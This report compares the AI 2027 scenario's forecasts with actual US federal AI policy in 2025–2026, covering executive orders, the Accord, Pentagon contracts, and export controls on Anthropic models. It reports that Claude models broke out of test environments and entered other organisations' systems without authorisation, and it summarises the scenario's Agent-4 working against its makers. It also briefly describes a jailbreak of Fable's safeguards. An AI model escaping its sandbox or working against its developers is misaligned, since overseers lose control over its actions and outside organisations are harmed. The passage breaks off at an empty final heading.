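# AI 2027's predictions about the US government and actual federal AI policy, 2025–2026

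## What AI 2027 said the US government would do, and when

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project on 3 April 2025, is a forecast of AI's near future written as a month-by-month story. It has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a readable narrative. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company representing whichever American firm leads the field, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-4, each of which does more of the work of building the next, while a Chinese company called DeepCent tries to catch up. US officials learn of this in stages,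 and from early 2027 their response shapes much of the story.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises (structured role-play of an unfolding crisis) and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance specialists. Its writers worked through one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started over. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. The government events below all come before the split.

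The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, as they explained in a November 2025 note. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. They were also much more confident in their forecast through the end of 2026 than in the rest, and thought AI might improve up to five times faster or slower than they described for 2027. Most of the government actions in the scenario take place after 2026, in the less certain part of the forecast.

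### The dated predictions

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests | Private assurance |
| Early to mid 2026 | OpenBrain raises its security from level SL2 to SL3 | Company decision |
| Mid 2026 | Export controls help hold China to about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Existing regulation |
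| Late 2026 | The Defense Department slowly expands direct contracts with OpenBrain | Contract |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to security officials; the President decides against nationalisation for now and adds security requirements | Briefing, contract |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2; the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent | Direct intervention, covert action |
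| May 2027 | Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance within two months | Contract |
| July 2027 | Rival companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain; the President does not slow it | Inaction |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip controls, wiretaps employees and draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Regulation, surveillance, planning |
| October 2027 | Company and government representatives form a joint Oversight Committee | Expanded contract |

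In July 2025, the entry for late 2026 said the Defense Department would quietly begin contracting with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. The site now says the department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" such contracts. This wording assumes some contracts already exist and requires growth, so a first contract would satisfy only the earlier version. *AI 2027* added in a footnote that the deal would be an "Other Transaction" agreement, which avoids many ordinary procurement rules, with a DX rating, which puts it ahead of most other government orders. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had little confidence in those details and chose them for concreteness.

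To reach the 12% figure, Kokotajlo and colleagues supposed that China's stock of AI chips would double in the year to mid 2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip of 2024) to 3 million. Huawei would supply about 800,000 of the increase, smugglers about 450,000 and legal imports about 250,000. Kokotajlo and colleagues were therefore not assuming a complete ban, since legal sales made up a sixth of the growth.

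Legislation is almost absent from the table. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because only that branch could stop the company in time. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. When OpenBrain restricts knowledge of Agent-2 in January 2027, the people allowed to know include 50 officials: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the AI Safety Institute. None is from Congress, which enters the story in October 2027, when it issues subpoenas after a newspaper publishes a leaked memo.

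OpenBrain also has reasons to cooperate. The White House can cut red tape for it, help with its security, override state laws and perhaps hold back its competitors. In the AI Futures Project's short version of the plot, OpenBrain's leaders sign the government's contract to stay on good terms with the President. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter that governments in *AI 2027* are almost wholly absent from the invention of the technology, though they help with infrastructure, add security and eventually negotiate treaties. Clark found this plausible and "deeply worrying".

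### What pushes the government from one step to the next

In AI 2027, hacking is the first AI capability to alarm the US government. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and defence officials see a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staff memo sets out options up to full nationalisation, but the President's advisers from the technology industry argue against nationalisation, and the government only adds a few more security clauses to a contract.

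After the theft of Agent-2, the government uses those clauses to put military and intelligence personnel on site in the company's security team, where their first task is to prevent another theft. Chinese agents have used an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 by taking its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. By May, officials think the weights are safe enough and turn to protecting algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that an employee could pass on in conversation. Employees therefore need security clearances. This requirement pushes out some foreign staff, along with people whose politics look suspect and people sympathetic to AI safety, who officials fear may become whistleblowers.

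By August, OpenBrain's AI systems multiply the speed of its research by 25. The multiplier at its Chinese rival DeepCent is 10, and DeepCent is about two months behind. Officials now worry about AI systems that escape control, and the public dislikes the technology, but the White House believes that slowing down would mean catastrophic defeat by China. It therefore looks for ways to lengthen the lead, including tighter chip controls. It also draws up a contingency plan to take the data centres of trailing American companies under the DPA, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the national defence, and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that the plan would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty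 lead nowhere. In October, after the leaked memo reveals signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee that gives officials a share in OpenBrain's management but doesn't commit them to a halt.

AI 2027 relies heavily on the theft to explain the government's growing involvement in OpenBrain. Without it, the Pentagon would still be worried and the contract would still be stricter, but intelligence officers would have no obvious reason to move into the company's offices. The scenario also depends on OpenBrain being clearly ahead, since the government could hardly favour one firm if several were level. In its February 2026 grading of its own predictions, the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months. So small a gap weakens the case for a single favoured company, whether or not the scenario's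 other events occur.

### The security levels

The labels SL2 and SL3 come from a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The levels rank a company by the strongest attacker it can keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days |
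| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

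*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the security levels more exactly. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of that class who tries to steal its model weights in under two months. Dean expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay at SL2 until 2026, chiefly because around 1,000 employees at each company worked with the weights every day. In 2026 they would reach SL3 by restricting the fast internet connections out of their data centres. In the scenario, OpenBrain moves to SL4 only after the theft.

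Moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year even as a top government priority, and Dean thought private companies would probably need government help to get there. Security professionals polled at AI security workshops mostly agreed, though attendees may take the threat more seriously than most. If they are right, the government could offer companies help as well as impose requirements on them. Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than model weights because they are so small, and Dean gave them a separate scale. RAND has since done the same in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

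### How to score the predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, compared the scenario's figures with events up to the end of 2025 and concluded that progress was, on average, at about 65% of the predicted pace. Results varied by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the best model scored 74.5% in mid 2025, against a forecast of 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

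None of these figures is a separate score for government action, but the AI Futures Project did comment on two entries in the table above in its August review. It still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, though it admitted having no great sense of the true number. It thought Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve the SL3 security label because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though security might be better for model weights alone.

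Dividing the number of months from publication to a predicted event by the pace gives the event's adjusted timing. AI 2027 places the theft in February 2027, 22 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 22 months become about 34, which moves the theft to February 2028. At 75%, they become about 29, which moves it to September 2027. Multiplying by the pace instead converts a real date into a date in the story. Early December 2026, 20 months after publication, corresponds to about May 2026 in the story at the slower pace and July 2026 at the faster one. At either pace, even the expanded defence contracts that AI 2027 places in late 2026 are still to come.

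There are good reasons to distrust this calculation for political events. The pace comes from technical and commercial measures, most of which change gradually, whereas a theft or a leak can happen at any time. The one measure close to politics, how much the public cares about AI, was the AI Futures Project's biggest error by its own account. Political events also depend on who is in office. At a 65% pace, the Oversight Committee of October 2027 moves to February 2029, after the present presidential term ends. And adjusting for pace can only delay a prediction. If Washington relaxed the chip controls that AI 2027 predicted it would tighten, the prediction would be wrong at any pace.

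Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has deliberately left politics out of its forecasts, so they do not predict what the government will do. They describe what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 and urged the government to step in and slow the race.

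For the government predictions it is safer to start from the dates as the authors wrote them and treat the slower clocks as a possible excuse for lateness. Each prediction then gets one of five verdicts:

- Happened on time: the event took place in the month or part of the year that the authors named.
- Happened early: it took place before then.
- Happened in another form: officials pursued much the same end by different means, or for a different reason. The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic is one case to test against this label.
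- Did not happen when due: the date has passed without the event or a close substitute.
- Not yet due: the date lies after early December 2026, and nothing comparable has happened so far. This counts neither for the authors nor against them.

A predicted act and its predicted cause can get different verdicts. If officials demand tighter security at an AI company although nobody has stolen a model, AI 2027 was right about the demand but has yet to be proved right about its cause. The SL3 prediction is rated "did not happen when due" based on the authors' own assessment, though there is some doubt about the weights taken alone. At 75% of the predicted pace, its mid-2026 date would move to roughly the end of the year.

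## What federal orders and plans said

Since January 2025, most federal policy on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) has come in executive orders. An executive order is a binding instruction from the President to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on a private company only where an existing law allows it, and the next President can cancel it. In AI 2027, the executive branch also acts without Congress, but mostly by writing terms into a contract with one company.

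| Date | Text | Addressed to | What it asks of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Federal agencies | Nothing; it ends the reporting duties in Biden's Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Federal agencies | Help with testing and security, by agreement |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Early access to some models, if they choose |
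| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits, without legal force |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for the Accord | The same six | First steps by 31 December and 31 January |

None of these texts puts a new legal duty on an AI company.

### The duty to report, and its end

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe the training run, the protection of the model weights and the results of their own attempts to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. These rules would have covered AI 2027's fictional company OpenBrain, whose public model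 in late 2025 took ten times the threshold to train, by the AI Futures Project's figures.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, through Order 14148, according to his notice to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). All of these reporting duties lapsed with it. AI 2027 appeared ten weeks later, so its plot could reflect the change, and the revocation is not a failed prediction. The plot seems to assume that the duties had ended. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials because they might otherwise find out and be displeased, whereas Biden's rules would have required it to file reports.

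Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gives the order's stated policy, which was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Officials had 180 days to write a plan. *Executive Order*, by Gilbert (2025) for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that they also had to review existing policies that inhibited AI and change or revoke them. The order placed no requirements on companies.

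### The AI Action Plan and the renamed safety institute

The White House followed with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. It recommends more than 90 actions, none of which takes effect until an agency carries it out. Many aim to reduce regulation. The White House wanted agencies to ask businesses which federal rules held AI back, look for rules to repeal, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal money. It also wanted a review of Biden-era Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI development.

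The plan's passages on security are closer to AI 2027. The plan recommended that a Commerce Department centre work with developers to examine frontier models for national security risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also called for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. In AI 2027, China uses an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2. For the military's and intelligence agencies' own AI work, the White House wanted new technical standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, a level RAND calls SL5. Dean had argued that companies would probably need government help to reach that level. The plan offered some help but made none of it compulsory.

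In 2025 the White House also recommended agreements giving the Defense Department priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. In AI 2027, officials don't draw up similar plans until August 2027, when they consider taking rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain. The actual recommendation is far milder because companies would sign in advance and none would lose a data centre to a competitor. Still, officials had begun thinking about who would control computing power in a crisis two years earlier than in the scenario.

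On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also gave it the task of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. AI 2027, published two months before the change, uses the old name in its February 2027 entry, where the AI Safety Institute is among the bodies that see Agent-2. The error is small because the renamed centre still tests models.

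The administration was still publicly emphasizing opportunity well into 2026. In February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, reminded delegates that Vice President JD Vance had sought to move the AI conversation "from safety to opportunity" in Paris a year earlier (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Two months before the speech, Trump had signed an order against the patchwork of state AI laws. Relief from state law is one of the favours OpenBrain can hope for in AI 2027.

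### The turn in June 2026

Policy changed direction on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to start hardening military, intelligence and civilian computer systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

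In Section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

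The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those other partners. Many summaries give the period as 30 days before public release, but public release could come much later. In May, the White House had postponed an earlier draft that reportedly called for 90 days, and AI companies had objected. If their objections shortened the period, industry softened a presidential decision much as the President's technology advisers do in AI 2027.

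The order also provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause applies only to that section and does not limit other legal powers, including the export controls that the government used against Anthropic that same month. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, describes the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The earlier texts had focused mostly on AI as an asset.

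Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished a day later.

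The benchmark is classified and participation is voluntary, so outsiders can't tell from these documents whether any developer has handed over a model or declined to. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, thought the process could still influence how companies develop advanced AI. That may be right, but the evidence would have to come from what the companies do.

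### The Accord and its deadlines

Another worry grew over the summer, about AI systems that hack without being told to. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connected these cases with the wording of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.

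They made four commitments:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its makers intend) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems found.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
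- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The Accord has no legal force, and it mentions possible future laws or regulations without proposing any. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Trump had political reasons to sign something before the November midterm elections. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

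The government's side of the arrangement is a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The story's title suggests that the White House wanted the group to prevent overregulation.

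On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The pledge on the board committee is weaker. Companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the auditor pledge by signing a contract on 31 December, even if nobody had examined a model by then. All these dates are still ahead, so nobody can yet say which companies have complied.

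### How the texts compare with the scenario

Through February 2026, federal policy appeared to be moving away from what AI 2027 predicted. Trump had ended compulsory reporting, Lutnick had removed the word "safety" from the testing institute's name, and the White House was promising to leave industry alone. These moves are only weak evidence against the scenario's early entries, because its government does very little before 2027. They count more against the later entries, in which the government puts intelligence officers inside a company, because a President who tells companies to police themselves may never do that.

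In AI 2027, officials first become alarmed about AI because of hacking, and Order 14409 of June 2026 sorts models by hacking ability alone. The Action Plan had called for CAISI to lead the testing. Under the order, the NSA's director designates the covered models, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted on the design of the process. This shift towards the security agencies came 14 months after AI 2027 was published, compared with 22 months in the scenario, even though AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. AI 2027 was right about what would prompt federal action and that security agencies would take a larger role, but the sceptics have the better case so far on how strong the measures would be.

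OpenBrain's February 2027 presentation of Agent-2 to security officials is rated "happened in another form". In the scenario, one favoured company gives a briefing. Order 14409 instead provides a standing channel through which any developer can show unreleased models to the government. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House denied being in the business of "picking winners and losers". By then eight companies had agreements to deploy AI on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

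AI's predicted rise from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities is harder to score because no such list is public. A presidential order on AI and hacking, a signing with six companies and a task force under the intelligence director all suggest that AI became a higher priority, and all came before February 2027. The verdict for the rise in priority is therefore "happened early", but the exact ranks can't be scored.

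The extra security requirements of February 2027 are "not yet due", and these texts contain no precursor to them. Order 14409 lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among its aims, but no later section requires an AI company to guard its model weights. The Accord's four commitments cover models that escape their makers' systems, but not theft by intruders. In AI 2027, fear of theft drives policy from February 2027, and in August a much smaller group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, which they think is unlikely. The real White House addressed rogue AI first, 11 months earlier than in the story, and left the remedy to the companies.

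The Oversight Committee of October 2027 is also "not yet due". The Accord's board committees and the Super Intelligence Force resemble it slightly. The board committees sit inside the companies but don't include government officials, while the Force consists of officials but has no say in how a company is run. The fictional committee gives officials a role in running OpenBrain, under a contract the company has signed. Trump said in September that a 10-person board to police AI tools was under consideration, but he named no members and described no powers. Counting any of these as the committee "in another form" would stretch the label too far, because the scenario predicts shared control.

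### A forecast that officials had read

In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, referring to Kokotajlo and AI 2027. The scenario had therefore reached the vice president within seven weeks of publication. The AI Futures Project gave predictive accuracy as its goal, but it also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Officials who read a forecast can affect whether it comes true, either by acting on it or by taking it as a warning and preventing what it predicts.

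Vance's next answer is evidence against any strong influence. When asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know and wondered whether China would pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quoted this answer and concluded that if the scenario was meant to make such officials take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. The answer is close to the view of the scenario's White House, which refuses to slow down in August 2027 for fear of losing to China. But Vance had already argued for opportunity over safety in Paris in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, so the scenario more likely described an existing view than created one.

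Models that could hack were a more direct cause of the June order than anything Vance read, and no official text cites AI 2027 as a reason for anything. Still, because at least one person in the White House had seen the scenario, any match between it and these texts is slightly weaker evidence of foresight.

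## How the government dealt with the AI companies

### Defense Department contracts

The Defense Department was buying from AI companies well before late 2026, when AI 2027 has it expand its contracts with OpenBrain. It began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In June 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototypes in combat and office work. In July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million, for AI agents that could carry out tasks across the department's missions. The OpenAI deal was an "other transaction" agreement, the type that AI 2027 had named in a footnote with little confidence.

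The department therefore moved more than a year earlier than in the scenario and divided its money evenly among four companies. By June 2026, eight companies had agreements covering classified networks. But the department could pay each of the four at most $200 million, less than 1% of the $35 billion that the AI Futures Project imagined OpenBrain earning in 2026. The scenario's government controls OpenBrain mainly through clauses in its defence contract, and a company that earns so little from the Pentagon can afford to refuse a clause.

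### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms did not let customers use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

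In a public statement that day, Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits, or to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut its products out of military systems. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

The government carried out only the second threat, and went further. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these steps and calls the record offered to justify them "slim". The Pentagon's chief information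 officer then gave the department up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The judges also accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

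On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, while civilian agencies may use it.

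In AI 2027, OpenBrain accepts each new clause, and officials worry that someone will steal its model. Hegseth worried instead that Anthropic would limit what the military could do. The Pentagon's expulsion of Anthropic also makes the scenario's next steps harder to carry out there. If the February 2027 security requirements and the May 2027 clearances come through a defence contract, they can't reach the company.

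### The alarm over Mythos and the order against Fable

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in early April 2026 and said publicly that it was too dangerous to release. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company warned of severe fallout for economies, public safety and national security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also withholds Agent-2 from the public in January 2027, but officials are the only outsiders it shares the model with. Alarm over Mythos led to Order 14409 of 2 June, which provides for voluntary testing of models that can hack.

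On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

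The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of not taking a request for fixes seriously. Several people told the outlet that officials had warned the company beforehand that Fable would be the first test case for the new order. A source close to Anthropic disputed the accusation, saying that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

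The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Fox Business described a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has published no contrary evidence. The eventual remedy, a classifier aimed at one technique, is also more consistent with a narrow flaw than with a complete failure of the safeguards.

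The legal basis was just as unclear, because the Commerce Department never published its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to bar all foreigners everywhere from a previously uncontrolled product. The order covered foreign staff in California because US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export, even inside the country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order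 the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Officials later asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), which points towards caution, although OpenAI got a request rather than an order.

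Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did in the meantime and what it promised:

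- A new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests.
- Government evaluators get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research, and works towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

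The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Order 14409 had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic expanded its offer of access while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market, so the offer was less voluntary than the order's term suggests.

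### Whether AI 2027 predicted the Fable fight

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, counted this episode as one of its successes. In *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that AI 2027 had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". His footnote quotes his post of 8 April 2025, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In that earlier post, he expected hacking to frighten people before bioterrorism did, and "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI mastered hacking. He expected AI companies to end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners" rather than fully nationalised.

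That describes June 2026 very well. Fourteen months after the post, officials used an export law to treat a commercial chatbot as a dangerous material. But Alexander presented these as his own opinions, not necessarily those of the other authors, and the scenario should be judged on its own text.

AI 2027 predicted the trigger correctly. In its scenario, hacking first makes officials take AI seriously. Foreign staff then lose their places at the leading company in May 2027, and allied governments are not told about the newest models. The real order shut out both foreign staff and allies, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

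The two cases differ in why foreigners lost access and for how long. In AI 2027, the clearances are meant to keep research secrets from China, and people who fail to get one permanently lose their work on the models. The June order addressed the risk that users might turn Fable into a hacking tool. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees because of how export law defines an export, and they regained access within three weeks.

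AI 2027 also describes a public release that the government might have stopped. In July 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-3-mini on sale, although an outside tester has found that a modified version gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for building a biological weapon. The White House allows the sale because it is protecting the country's leading AI company, whose rivals have just asked unsuccessfully for rules to slow it down. In reality, the White House shut down a leading company's product over what may have been a minor flaw, with no publicly known theft or Chinese involvement.

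Alexander's claim is fair if it means that AI hacking would bring the government into a leading company's affairs. AI 2027 has the White House put OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" in February 2027, and the verdict on that prediction is "happened in another form". The scenario didn't predict a fight, since OpenBrain and the government hardly disagree about anything before October 2027.

### Security, theft and distillation

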